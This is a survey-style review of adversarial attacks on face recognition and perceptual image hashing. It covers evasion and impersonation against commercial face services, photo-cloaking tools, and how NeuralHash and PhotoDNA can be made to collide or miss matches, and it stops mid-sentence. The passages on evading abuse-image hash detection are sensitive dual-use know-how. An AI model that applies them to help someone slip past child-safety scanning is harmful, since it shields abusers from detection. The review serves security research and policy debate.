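The software that finds, crops and resizes a face can also weaken an attack. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, isolated the effect of this preprocessing by using the same ArcFace network for both the attack and recognition. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 people with three evasion methods and varied the face detector and the resizing method.

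When the attacker and the recognition system used the same face detector, nearly every altered photograph failed to match. With different detectors, the attack's success rate fell as low as 22 per cent. The resizing method made little difference. Each detector crops the face differently, so the altered pixels land in different places and the network gives weight to different parts of the face. In one comparison, the overlap between the two crops explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

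The alteration loses some strength even when the detectors are the same, because it slightly moves the box that the detector draws. For one method, the average cosine between an original photograph and its altered version was −0.58 when Croft and colleagues kept the original box. When they ran the detector again on the altered picture, the average rose to −0.30, which is still far below any sensible threshold for a match.

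An unusual detector is not reliable protection for an operator. Croft and colleagues set their threshold to accept one pair of strangers in 20 as a match, which is extremely lenient, and more of the altered photographs would have gone unmatched at a stricter threshold. They also found that attackers can compensate for not knowing which detector an operator uses. When they computed the alterations for several detectors, one method's success rate against the detector that had resisted it best rose from 66 to 90 per cent.

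Social networks also recompress the pictures people upload. *Three-in-One* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that JPEG compression changes which parts of an altered face a neural network responds to and can undo the alteration. The paper studied face search systems that compare short binary hashes by Hamming distance. Its method allows for compression in advance, and improved protection by up to 10 per cent over earlier methods on pictures that had passed through Facebook, WeChat or Weibo.

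### Impersonation at strict thresholds

A strict threshold should protect against impersonation. Amazon recommends a confidence threshold of at least 99 out of 100 when police use Rekognition, its commercial face recognition service. Earlier impersonation attacks made without inside knowledge of the system either needed thousands of queries or almost always failed at that threshold.

Kim and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the service's model or the enrolled person, but can submit 100 images and see the confidence score for each. At threshold 99, Rekognition accepted the attack's image as the enrolled person in 92.8 per cent of cases on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and in 95 and 97 per cent on two other standard collections. When they reran an earlier attack with the same number of queries, it succeeded in 0.33 per cent of cases.

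The false match rate doesn't measure this risk, because it covers only accidental matches between strangers. At a rate of one in a million, 100 photographs of random strangers would have about one chance in 10,000 of producing a match. But an attacker can use a confidence score to judge roughly how close the enrolled face lies to a face they already have. Because a public network arranges faces in nearly the same way as Amazon's, an attacker with enough of these scores can estimate where the enrolled face lies in the public network's space.

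The results on public models support this explanation. At a false match rate of one in a million, the attack succeeded in 33 to 89 per cent of cases against three networks whose parameters it did not use. It succeeded least often against the network that differed from the attacker's in architecture, training loss and training data.

Two defences follow from the explanation. The service can return only a yes or no instead of a score, although Kim and colleagues note that insiders might still see the raw scores. A developer can also train a network to arrange faces differently from public networks. The attack succeeded against one such network only 0.13 per cent of the time, but the attacker kept the same substitute, and one that arranged faces more like the target network might do better.

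A human reviewer might also stop the attack, but nobody would notice it at an unattended gate. The accepted images did not look much like the people they matched, even though some scored higher than a second genuine photograph.

### Liveness checks and real deployments

Kim and colleagues submitted files directly to Amazon's software and did not attack a system in use. To pass a border gate, somebody would have to hold up the image on paper or a screen, or wear it as a mask. A liveness check, also called presentation attack detection, tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. It may well stop such an attempt, but it is separate from the embedding and does not correct it. If the image passes the check, or if a service accepts uploaded pictures without one, the network will still report a match.

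The checks can also fail. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a 3D-printed surface on the face got past both recognition and anti-spoofing software.

A liveness check does little against evasion, because a person with a patch on the forehead is alive and therefore passes. Staff at a gate can ask for the patch to be removed, and a traveller who isn't recognised stays outside. A street camera offers neither safeguard, and a scarf or mask is a simpler way to evade it than a computed pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that covering the face usually gives stronger anonymity than their paint.

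Several participants in their trial found that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they were wearing the paint. This is plausible because Face ID has a strict threshold, but that also makes a failed unlock easy to cause. The anecdote is the closest the trial came to testing a deployed product. It is much weaker evidence than a controlled test, and it concerns only evasion.

The tests on Amazon's and Microsoft's services are stronger evidence because they used commercial software, but the researchers supplied the galleries and chose the conditions. None of these tests shows that criminals use such attacks, and the fraud attempts ID.me recorded were of other kinds.

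### Cloaking one's own photographs

Shan and colleagues built Fawkes in response to Clearview AI, a company that had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the internet to identify people. Before posting pictures, a user runs Fawkes to add faint changes, called cloaks, that move each picture's embedding towards another person's. If a company then collects the cloaked pictures, its system associates the user's name with the wrong part of the embedding space. A later, unaltered photograph from a street camera has its usual embedding, which is far from those stored under the user's name.

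Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes gave at least 95 per cent protection against facial recognition in their experiments, and 100 per cent against the services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. By April 2021 people had downloaded it more than 500,000 times.

Cherepanova and colleagues objected that the commercial tests had used a gallery of only 50 images, and that Fawkes assumed a company would train its model on each individual's photographs. Large systems generally use a network trained beforehand and look up the nearest stored embedding. Cherepanova's team built their own tool, LowKey, and compared it with Fawkes by cloaking the stored photographs of 100 people. The Amazon gallery also held a million images of strangers, while the Microsoft gallery held only images of the 530 people in the collection. The table shows how often each service recognised the cloaked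 people from new photographs.

| Stored photographs | Amazon, nearest match | Amazon, top 50 | Microsoft, nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

An investigator who looks through 50 candidates would hardly notice that somebody had used Fawkes. LowKey, however, worked almost perfectly on both services, even though its designers had no knowledge of either model. This was very strong evidence of transfer in early 2021, but the people in the pictures need protection that lasts.

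### Shifting a stored photograph or shifting the query

A user can cloak the stored photograph, as with Fawkes and LowKey, or alter the query, as when someone walks past a camera wearing a patch. The distance between two embeddings is the same whichever picture is altered, but the two approaches differ in practice in how many altered pictures have to work and in which side can respond to the other.

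A search returns the nearest stored embedding, so a single uncloaked photograph in the gallery can be enough to identify somebody. Even if all of a person's photographs are cloaked, every cloak has to work. If cloaks failed independently on 5 per cent of photographs, a person with 20 in the gallery would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one match. Relatives, employers and newspapers also post pictures, and Shan and colleagues acknowledged that users are unlikely to control them all.

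They nevertheless reported over 80 per cent protection when half of the collected photographs were uncloaked, by adding an extra, invented identity. The disagreement is partly about how the search works. A classifier trained on all of someone's pictures is fitted to both the cloaked and the clean ones, whereas a nearest-neighbour search can match a new photograph to a clean one regardless of the cloaked ones. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, found a similar difference even when every picture was cloaked. A simple classifier on top of the embeddings misidentified cloaked users at least 93 per cent of the time, and a nearest-neighbour search 73 to 77 per cent of the time. When they left one picture uncloaked, protection in the nearest-neighbour search dropped sharply.

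The order of events matters even more, because a person has to cloak a photograph before publishing it, and the searcher chooses a model afterwards. Somebody who alters their appearance in front of a camera can respond to the system already in place and change the pattern if it stops working.

### The searcher moves last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' main argument against cloaking is that the user has to act first. Once a company has copied a photograph, the user can no longer change the cloak on it. The cloak must defeat every model the company might adopt while the face stays recognisable, which can easily be ten years, and the company needs only one model that resists it. A better cloak does not remove the company's advantage, because the company can ignore new photographs and keep using the old ones. They therefore conclude that there is no arms race between users and companies.

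They tested two ways for a company to respond. The faster is to run the public cloaking tool on other people's photographs and train a network to give the cloaked and clean versions similar embeddings. An ordinary network misidentified cloaked users in 55 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for everyone else. After the extra training, it made no more errors on cloaked users than on the average person. This is easier than general robust training because the cloak is fixed before the new network is trained. They also trained a detector that picked out cloaked pictures with 99.8 per cent precision and recall, so using a cloak could draw attention to the user.

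A slower way to defeat cloaking is to wait for newer face networks. The original Fawkes of July 2020 worked well only against the network it was built to fool. An update in April 2021 also defeated FaceNet and ArcFace, but it failed against MagFace, a face network published a month earlier. Switching to the new version did little for earlier users. When half of a person's photographs carried the old cloak and half the new one, a network that the new cloak alone had fooled completely was wrong only 6 per cent of the time.

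LowKey lasted better, defeating every conventional face network in the study, including MagFace. It failed against a version of CLIP, a general image network from OpenAI, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. That model misidentified LowKey users only 16 per cent of the time, though it correctly identified about 92 per cent of unaltered photographs, compared with 96.6 per cent for MagFace. A company can avoid this loss of accuracy by running MagFace first and using the adapted CLIP only when MagFace finds no confident match. In their tests, this preserved both accuracy and robustness.

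The argument about timing is sound, but it justifies the word "never" only if later models do resist earlier cloaks, which is an empirical question. The evidence that models can resist LowKey came from one specially adapted model that no face recognition company was known to use. The experiments made the searcher's task easier by using a tidy collection of celebrity photographs and one cloaked user at a time, but they also favoured the user, because the cloaks were not tested against an unfamiliar cropping method.

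The faster response doesn't depend on progress, though, and it worked against both tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness in each user's cloak might block it, because the company could not then learn the cloak from the public tool. Nobody had designed such a cloak when they wrote, and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waited.

### Do newer cloaks change the picture?

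In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer than most earlier methods. Their tool, FaceCloak, makes one mask per person, which the user can add to any photograph. In tests on two collections of 500 people each, six face networks failed to return the right person first for 81 to 88 per cent of masked photographs on average. The right person was missing from the top five results for 75 to 83 per cent.

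But these tests reverse the arrangement of Fawkes and LowKey, because the masked photograph is the query and the gallery holds unmasked photographs of the same person. The mask protects someone from a stranger who copies their masked profile picture and searches for more pictures of them. It doesn't protect someone photographed by a street camera, because that picture has no mask. Lv and colleagues have the same aim and also report some success on Google Images.

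These users don't have the advantage of someone who alters a query, because their query is a published photograph, which the searcher can keep and try again next year with another model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' argument about timing therefore applies in full. The 81 to 88 per cent measures protection against networks that already exist, which LowKey had in 2021. A single mask for all of a person's photographs also pulls them towards the same distant face, so the masked pictures could end up close to each other, and a search that starts from one might find the rest.

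Later research is consistent with the 2021 results. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) notes that commercial services are patched periodically, and reports that updates to Fawkes had little effect on its protection against them. JPEG compression and added noise also weakened Fawkes. A newer method of removing cloaks uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. According to *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025), these models can treat a faint alteration as noise and remove it, so a searcher can clean old photographs without replacing the face network.

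Cloaking can still frustrate a searcher who uses an ordinary tool and makes no special effort, which may be enough against a curious stranger. Users cannot check whether it works, because they do not have access to the searcher's model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry most about people who trust the cloak and so post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. They call instead for laws restricting face recognition. They add that even a perfect cloak would come too late for most adults, since a company can limit its search to photographs posted before the first cloaking tools appeared.

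## NeuralHash: forced and missed matches in a learned image hash

People who cloak their photographs have to act before they know which network a searcher will use, but an attacker facing NeuralHash could have studied the network itself. Apple planned to check photographs on the user's device before they went to iCloud, its online storage service, so every phone had to contain the network, and anyone with enough skill could extract it.

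### From a photograph to 96 bits

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the NeuralHash network from a Mac and described each stage. The software first resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the input is 388,800 numbers, about five times as many as FaceNet's NN3 takes. A convolutional network with 1.8 million parameters turns them into an embedding of 128 numbers. Charikar's method then reduces the embedding to 96 bits, using one hyperplane for each bit.

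| Stage | FaceNet | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Cropped face, 160 by 160 pixels in NN3 | Whole picture, 360 by 360 pixels |
| Pair that training draws together | Two photographs of one person | A picture and an altered copy of it |
| Embedding | 128 numbers, rescaled to length 1 | 128 numbers |
| Stored item | The embedding, 128 bytes | 96 bits, or 12 bytes |
| Rule for a match | Distance below a threshold | All 96 bits equal |

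The two systems work in nearly the same way until they produce the embedding, but they differ in what they count as alike. Apple trained its network by contrastive learning, which needs no names or labels. The software pairs each training picture with an altered copy of itself (a positive pair) and with a different picture (a negative pair). In the classic form of the method, a positive pair at distance $D$ adds $D^2$ to the loss and a negative pair adds $\max(0,\,m-D)^2$, where $m$ is a margin. If $m$ is 1, a picture and its altered copy 0.3 apart add 0.09, and two unrelated pictures 0.6 apart add 0.16. Unrelated pictures more than 1 apart add nothing. Apple has not said which version of the loss it used or which pictures it trained on.

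FaceNet's triplet loss stops pulling two photographs of a person together once photographs of everyone else are far enough away. The classic contrastive loss keeps pulling copies of an image together until the distance between them is zero, which suits a system that needs copies to have identical hashes. Nothing in Apple's description suggests that NeuralHash was trained on adversarially altered images, and FaceNet was not trained on them either.

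### How a small move flips a bit

Let $z$ be the embedding and $b_i$ a vector perpendicular to hyperplane $i$. The network's score for that hyperplane is $y_i=b_i\cdot z$, and the bit is 1 if the score is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues give an example in *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash* in which the scores 20.54, 9.33, 8.81, −7.33 and 5.37 become the bits 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The bit depends only on the score's sign, so scores of 0.01 and 20 give the same bit, but the bit is much easier to flip when the score is 0.01.

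Take an embedding of only two numbers, (0.60, 0.80), and three hyperplanes. The table shows what happens when the embedding moves to (0.59, 0.81).

| Vector $b_i$ | Score before | Bit | Score after | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.59 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | −0.80 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| (0.80, −0.59) | 0.008 | 1 | −0.006 | 0 |

The hash changes from 101 to 100, although the embedding turns by less than one degree. The cosine between the old and new embeddings is 0.9999, so a face system would treat them as practically identical.

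NeuralHash uses 96 hyperplanes, so an image's embedding often lies close to at least one of them. By Charikar's formula, a random hyperplane separates two vectors one degree apart with probability 1/180. If Apple's hyperplanes behave like independent random ones, rotating an embedding by one degree changes at least one of the 96 bits 41 per cent of the time. A copy's embedding would have to stay within about 0.2 degrees of the original's to keep all 96 bits 90 per cent of the time.

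Apple could have tolerated a few wrong bits by also storing the neighbours of each hash, but the number of codes to store grows quickly, from 97 within one bit of a given hash (counting the hash itself) to about 65 million within five.

The developer who first extracted the network warned that different devices produce slightly different hashes, because rounding errors accumulate over its more than 200 layers. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* treats this as a minor operational problem. Struppek's team compared their rebuilt network with a separately extracted copy on 100,000 pictures and found a difference of only one bit in one hash.

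### Attacking the scores instead of the bits

Cutting scores into bits may not protect the system from attacks that follow gradients, but it does hide the gradient from an attacker who looks only at the bits. A bit stays the same while its score moves, then flips, so its rate of change with respect to any pixel is zero almost everywhere. That attacker could not calculate which way to change the pixels.

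However, an attacker who has the network can calculate the scores before the cut, and these respond smoothly to every pixel. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, described this approach the year before Apple announced NeuralHash. Struppek and colleagues used a similar objective to force collisions. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the target hash has a 1 in position $i$, and −1 if it has a 0. The quantity to reduce is

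$$L=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}\max(0,\,-t_i\,y_i).$$

A score adds to the loss only when it is on the wrong side of its hyperplane. The amount added is its distance from zero, so the attacker learns both that the bit is wrong and how far the score has to move. In the small example, turning 101 into 100 requires correcting only one score, which is wrong by 0.008. To evade detection, the attacker pushes scores away from the original bits instead of towards those of a target image. In both cases, a second term penalises visible changes to the picture.

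An attacker can also ignore the hyperplanes. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer pointed out that if two pictures have the same embedding, every later step must give the same result for both. In their experiments, attacks carried over especially well between hashes built on the same network, whatever method turned the embedding into bits. Keeping the hyperplanes secret would therefore do little to protect a system whose network is public.

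Wong, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust to adversarial detection avoidance attacks*, tested whether converting embeddings to bits makes evasion harder. They attacked two versions of the winning network from a Facebook copy-detection competition, one comparing its raw embeddings of 256 numbers and the other comparing 256-bit hashes made from them. The attacker could only submit pictures and read the output. The attack succeeded on all 100 pictures in both versions and at all three thresholds tested. At the strictest threshold, using bits made almost no difference to how many altered pictures stayed below a fixed small amount of change, with 71 per cent doing so for embeddings and 73 per cent for hashes.

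An operator could hardly respond by loosening the threshold, because with a million stored pictures, even the strictest of the three thresholds would falsely flag 1 per cent of ordinary pictures. Wong and colleagues calculate that this would be 45 million pictures a day on WhatsApp.

### Forced collisions and evasion in numbers

Struppek and colleagues made a stand-in for the database of abuse images by hashing 20,580 photographs of dogs. They altered 10,000 unrelated pictures, aiming each at the stored hash nearest to its own, and forced an exact collision for 90.81 per cent of them. Following the scores took about 1,200 small adjustments on average, whereas matching a given 96-bit hash by blind guessing would take on the order of $2^{96}$ attempts, or nearly 80 billion billion billion.

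Aiming at the nearest stored hash makes the task easier. If hashes were random, a picture's hash would differ from a typical stored one in 48 bits and from the nearest of 20,580 in about 29. In Hintersdorf and colleagues' example, the hashes of a protest march photograph and its target differ in only 19 bits before the attack. The 90.81 per cent figure therefore applies to matching any picture in the database, and matching one chosen picture would probably be harder.

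The altered pictures had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Many had patches of colour that a viewer could notice on close inspection, although the attack stopped as soon as the hashes matched, without trying to clean up the patches.

Evasion was even easier than forcing a collision. The attack changed at least one bit of the hash for all 10,000 pictures and, by the usual measure of total pixel change, needed about one twenty-ninth as much alteration. A variant that altered as few pixels as possible worked on 98 per cent of pictures and changed about 22 pixels out of 129,600 on average. In the main test, the largest change in each picture averaged about half a brightness step, so saving the picture as an ordinary file might erase some of the changes.

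Flipping one bit defeats only a system that requires an exact match, as Apple's did. Struppek and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with a series of minimum distances, up to half of all the bits, and it succeeded for every picture at every distance. Unrelated hashes typically differ in about half their bits, so no usable threshold would catch a picture whose hash had changed that much. The average similarity score at half the bits was again 0.96, so the attack reduced visible quality about as much as forcing a collision did.

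Ordinary edits made without any knowledge of the network also change the hash. Forsyth (2021), in *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment for Apple, wrote that simple operations would leave it unchanged. Forsyth called the rate of missed matches "moderate" but argued that the system would still catch people who stored many known images. That is reasonable for people who don't try to evade detection, since someone storing 100 known images would still produce about 50 matches if the system missed half.

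Educated Guesswork observes that the two attacks depend on opposite properties. A perceptual hash is meant to resist evasion by changing little when the picture changes little, but this smoothness also lets an attacker move step by step towards a chosen code. NeuralHash was open to both attacks because it was smooth enough to make collisions easy but not stable enough to prevent evasion.

### From announcement to withdrawal

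Apple announced the plan in August 2021. The database would hold hashes of known abuse images from child protection organisations, including the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. On 18 August, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar reported finding the algorithm already in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system, and published a reconstruction. According to Educated Guesswork, Cory Cornelius then used the reconstruction to produce two different pictures with the same hash.

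MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported Apple's reply that the version with collisions was a generic one, not the final one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Apple never released it, so nobody could test it, but Green was probably right. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had already forced collisions on hashes built from six different networks, and new weights would not have changed the basic method. Struppek and colleagues thought that training on attacked pictures might help, and Sun and colleagues have since tested a defence for NeuralHash that needs no retraining.

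CADE Project's *Apple will not scan iCloud photos for CSAM* records that Apple paused the plan in September 2021. Apple dropped it in December 2022, and Gizmodo quotes Apple's statement that children can be protected "without companies combing through personal data". In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, Apple (2023) explained that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to surveillance of political or religious material. Apple called scanning systems "not foolproof" in the letter but did not mention forced collisions or evasion, so the withdrawal was not an admission that the hash had failed.

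The dispute over what Apple owes victims continued after the decision. In July 2026, a US judge dismissed a lawsuit over abuse material allegedly circulating on iCloud and said lawmakers should be the ones to protect children, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

### Apple's safeguards

Apple planned to make further checks after a NeuralHash match before reporting anyone. According to its *Security Threat Model Review* (Apple, 2021), its servers could decrypt nothing until an account had about 30 matches, and then only a small copy of each matching picture. A second, independent hash would check these copies against the database, and an Apple employee would then look at them before reporting the account.

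Apple chose the number 30 to protect against accidents. When it compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the real database, it found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million instead, which is about 33 times higher, although Apple describes the margin as two orders of magnitude. Suppose false matches are independent, and let $\lambda$ be the expected number in a photo library. The chance of at least 30 is then

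$$\sum_{j=30}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{j}}{j!}.$$

For a library of five million photographs, $\lambda=5$ and the sum is about 3 in 100 trillion. The chance stays below Apple's target of one in a trillion until the library approaches six million.

The weak point is the assumption that images match independently of one another. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, objected that Apple had disclosed almost nothing about its test photographs and that the hash might not treat all kinds of picture alike. Thirty nearly identical shots of one scene, for example, are likely to match or fail together. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, have since reported NeuralHash collisions found without using its internal parameters. But Apple's assumed rate left a lot of room for error, and a human check followed the matching.

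The threshold protects far less against an attacker. At a success rate of 90.81 per cent, 33 attempts produce about 30 colliding pictures, so the threshold multiplies the attacker's work by roughly 30 rather than by a trillion. The attacker also needs hashes from the real database, which Apple stored in encrypted form. Educated Guesswork expected some to leak anyway, because anyone who knows a picture in the database can compute its hash. For the attack to work, the victim would also have to keep the altered pictures and upload them to iCloud.

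The second hash is a better defence if it does not fail on the same pictures as the first. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that collisions computed for neural hashes almost never carried over to hand-designed ones, or the other way round, and recommended combining the two kinds. Two similar neural networks would offer less protection, since attacks can transfer between them, as they do between face networks. Apple did not say which kind of hash it had chosen as the second. Educated Guesswork guessed that the second hash resembled NeuralHash and suggested that Apple publish figures on how often both hashes collided on the same pictures. The second hash also had to stay secret, since an attacker who knew both could optimise a picture against both.

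Struppek and colleagues objected that a check on the server requires Apple to be able to read users' pictures. Apple's design partly addresses this by limiting its access to small copies of matching pictures, and only in accounts that exceed the match threshold. But if an attacker targeted an innocent user with forced collisions, Apple would see copies of the attacker's pictures.

Human review makes a false report unlikely. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver told Motherboard that forced collisions would only "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple filtered them out. Enough false alarms could still overwhelm the reviewers. Struppek and colleagues feared that a government might circulate political pictures altered to match the database to identify its critics. Under Apple's rules, a reviewer who saw a protest photograph would report nobody, so the government would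 also have to coerce the reviewers. Struppek and colleagues' 90.81 per cent success rate was against the first hash alone, so it is weak evidence of how often an attacker could get an innocent person reported.

These checks don't prevent evasion, because they apply only to pictures that match. Forsyth had argued that users would get no feedback from the system, so they could not tell which pictures were safe to upload. Once the network was public, anyone could compute a picture's hash at home and see whether altering the picture had changed it. Apple could have tried to hide the network, but it had promised that outside researchers could inspect the code to confirm what it did. Educated Guesswork found no clear countermeasure and concluded that the design depended on nobody seriously trying to evade it. Anyone who wanted to avoid matching could also turn off iCloud Photos.

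### Is the neural network to blame?

Hand-designed hashes are open to the same kind of attack. The simplest, aHash, shrinks a greyscale copy of the picture to a grid of blocks and gives each block a 1 if it is at least as bright as the average and a 0 otherwise. Each bit again comes from thresholding a score, here the block's brightness minus the average. This score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so an attacker can calculate each pixel's effect exactly without a neural network.

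Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer compared three hand-designed hashes with six neural ones, all 256 bits long. The middle column below shows how often each hash matched a lightly altered picture to its original in a large collection. The last column shows how often an attacker with full knowledge of the hash could force an exact collision.

| Hash | Found the original | Forced collisions |
|---|---|---|
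| aHash | 61.1% | 100% |
| dHash | 61.7% | 97.0% |
| pHash | 61.4% | 97.3% |
| AlexNet (neural) | 77.0% | 94.1% |
| Three ResNets (neural) | 86.4–86.9% | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B3 (neural) | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| EfficientNet-B5 (neural) | 83.8% | 100% |

The neural hashes were much better at ordinary image matching and no easier to force into a collision. Whether they needed smaller changes to the picture depends on the measure. By squared pixel differences, a collision in aHash took 8 to 32 times as much change as one in a neural hash. By structural similarity, the pictures altered to collide in aHash were closer to their originals, scoring 0.76 against 0.61 to 0.66 for the neural hashes. This is probably because aHash responds only to broad areas of light and dark, so an attacker has to lighten or darken whole areas, which adds up to a large change but leaves the detail in place.

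Researchers have also attacked hand-designed hashes in real use. Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, developed evasion attacks on aHash, dHash, pHash and Facebook's PDQ. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, manipulated image search engines that rely on perceptual hashes, with some success on Google and Yandex.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA matters most here because more than 70 companies use it. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), which reconstructs pictures from hashes, reports that Microsoft kept the algorithm secret, but it leaked and attacks soon followed. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues forced collisions and evaded detection on both PhotoDNA and PDQ. They judged that existing perceptual hashes would probably not withstand attack if companies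 moved them onto users' devices. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (2026), Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expressed "serious doubts" about using PhotoDNA for large-scale detection at all. According to CyberInsider, they found that the hash depends largely on simple sums of pixel values, which makes it easier to manipulate than people had believed.

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reached a different conclusion, finding PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash significantly robust to evasion in its tests. An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows and how much visible change is acceptable, so the result may well hold for the attacks it tried. But those failures don't rule out other methods, and Struppek and colleagues changed the hash of every picture they tried.

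An attacker can follow the gradient of any hash that responds smoothly to pixels, whether its designers wrote the formula by hand or trained it, so the neural network is not the root of the problem. NeuralHash differed from PhotoDNA because Apple planned to put it on users' devices, which gave every potential attacker a copy from the start. PhotoDNA's users could at least keep the algorithm on their own servers and hope it stayed secret.

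## Unaltered faces that collide in NeuralHash and PhotoDNA

Struppek and colleagues had to alter pictures to make them collide in NeuralHash. In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven, looked instead for collisions between unaltered photographs. They hashed large collections with NeuralHash and PhotoDNA and searched for matches, which required no knowledge of how either hash works internally. Portraits collided far more often than other pictures.

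### What counted as a false match

The researchers used 202,599 pictures from each of two public collections: PASS, which contains no people, and CelebA, which consists of celebrity portraits. They also made four blurred versions of CelebA, because abuse images often have blurred faces. In three they blurred the whole picture (lightly, moderately or heavily), and in the fourth only the face.

Two pictures with the same hash are a false match only if they look different, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had to set aside the true copies. In CelebA, they identified at least 4,629 images as duplicates or near-duplicates. Some were identical, some were the same photograph with another filter, and some were separate shots with almost the same pose. They judged likeness directly, by colour, structure, content and noise, because no single similarity formula covers all four. When they could not decide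 whether a colliding pair looked alike, they counted it as a true match, which keeps the number of false matches down.

### Twelve collisions among the portraits

The table gives the NeuralHash results. A copy counts as missed if its hash differs from the original's in even one bit.

| Images | False collisions | Images hashed before the first | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human scenes | 0 | none found | not measured |
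| Faces, unblurred | 12 | about 70,000 | 64.7% |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | about 38,000 | 65.9% |
| Only the face blurred | 6 | about 70,000 | 77.3% |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | about 6,200 | 57.9% |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | about 3,100 | 47.3% |

With an ideal 96-bit hash, the first collision would take around $2^{48}$ images, or 280 trillion. With unblurred faces, it took about $2^{16}$ images, or 65,000. Heavy blur makes different portraits look more alike to people too, so the last two rows are less surprising than the 12 collisions among sharp photographs.

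The paper describes these as the first exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) had already reported two. Brad Dwyer, a founder of the computer vision company, hashed the 1.43 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard research dataset. Photographs of a nail and a ski had the same hash, as did photographs of a hatchet and a nematode worm.

Dwyer's search of ImageNet covered about a trillion pairs of pictures, while the PASS sample of non-human scenes contains about 20 billion. If PASS pictures collided as rarely as ImageNet's, the expected number of collisions among them would be 0.04, so finding none is weak evidence that scenes can't collide. Pairs of CelebA faces collided about 300 times as often as pairs of ImageNet pictures.

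### Why portraits share bits

Each bit of a NeuralHash depends on which side of a hyperplane the picture's embedding lies. Ideally, half of all pictures lie on each side. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 30,000 pictures of each type, including non-human scenes and faces, and counted how often each bit was 1. For non-human scenes, every bit was 1 between 35 and 65 per cent of the time. For unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and two of those each had the same value for more than 80 per cent of pictures. For heavily blurred faces, 61 bits fell outside the range.

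A biased bit does less to tell pictures apart. If bit $i$ is 1 for a share $p_i$ of pictures, two random pictures agree on it with probability $p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2$. That is 50 per cent for a fair bit and 68 per cent for a bit that is 1 four times in five. If the bits are independent of one another, the chance that all $n$ agree is the product

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2\bigr).$$

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated from the measured biases that the first collision among unblurred faces should appear after about $2^{43.5}$ images, or 12 trillion. Bias therefore explains only a small part of the drop from $2^{48}$ to $2^{16}$.

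Most of the drop must come from bits that vary together. If two bits always matched, comparing both would be no better than comparing one. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often each pair of bits had the same value. Fair, independent bits would agree half the time. The share of pairs that agreed less than 40 or more than 60 per cent of the time was 0.2 per cent for scenes, 14 per cent for unblurred faces and 48 per cent for heavily blurred ones. This measure can't fully separate correlation from bias, because two independent bits that are each 1 four times in five also agree 68 per cent of the time. The collisions are better evidence of correlation, since bias alone would almost never have produced one in a collection this small.

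The likely reason is that CelebA portraits are similar as whole pictures, and most show a face from the front. Their embeddings would lie close together, and a hyperplane that misses the cluster gives nearly all of them the same bit. By Charikar's formula, a random hyperplane has a one in five chance of separating two embeddings that are 36 degrees apart. The chance that none of 96 independent hyperplanes separates them is $0.8^{96}$, or about one in 2 billion, which is close to the collision rate for faces. The angles between embeddings of real portraits presumably vary, and most collisions come from the closest pairs.

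### Effective hash length

Collisions appear early because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of pictures. Twenty-three people form 253 pairs, which is why two of them probably share a birthday even though there are 365 days to choose from. For $N$ pictures and a collision probability $p$ per pair, the expected number of colliding pairs is

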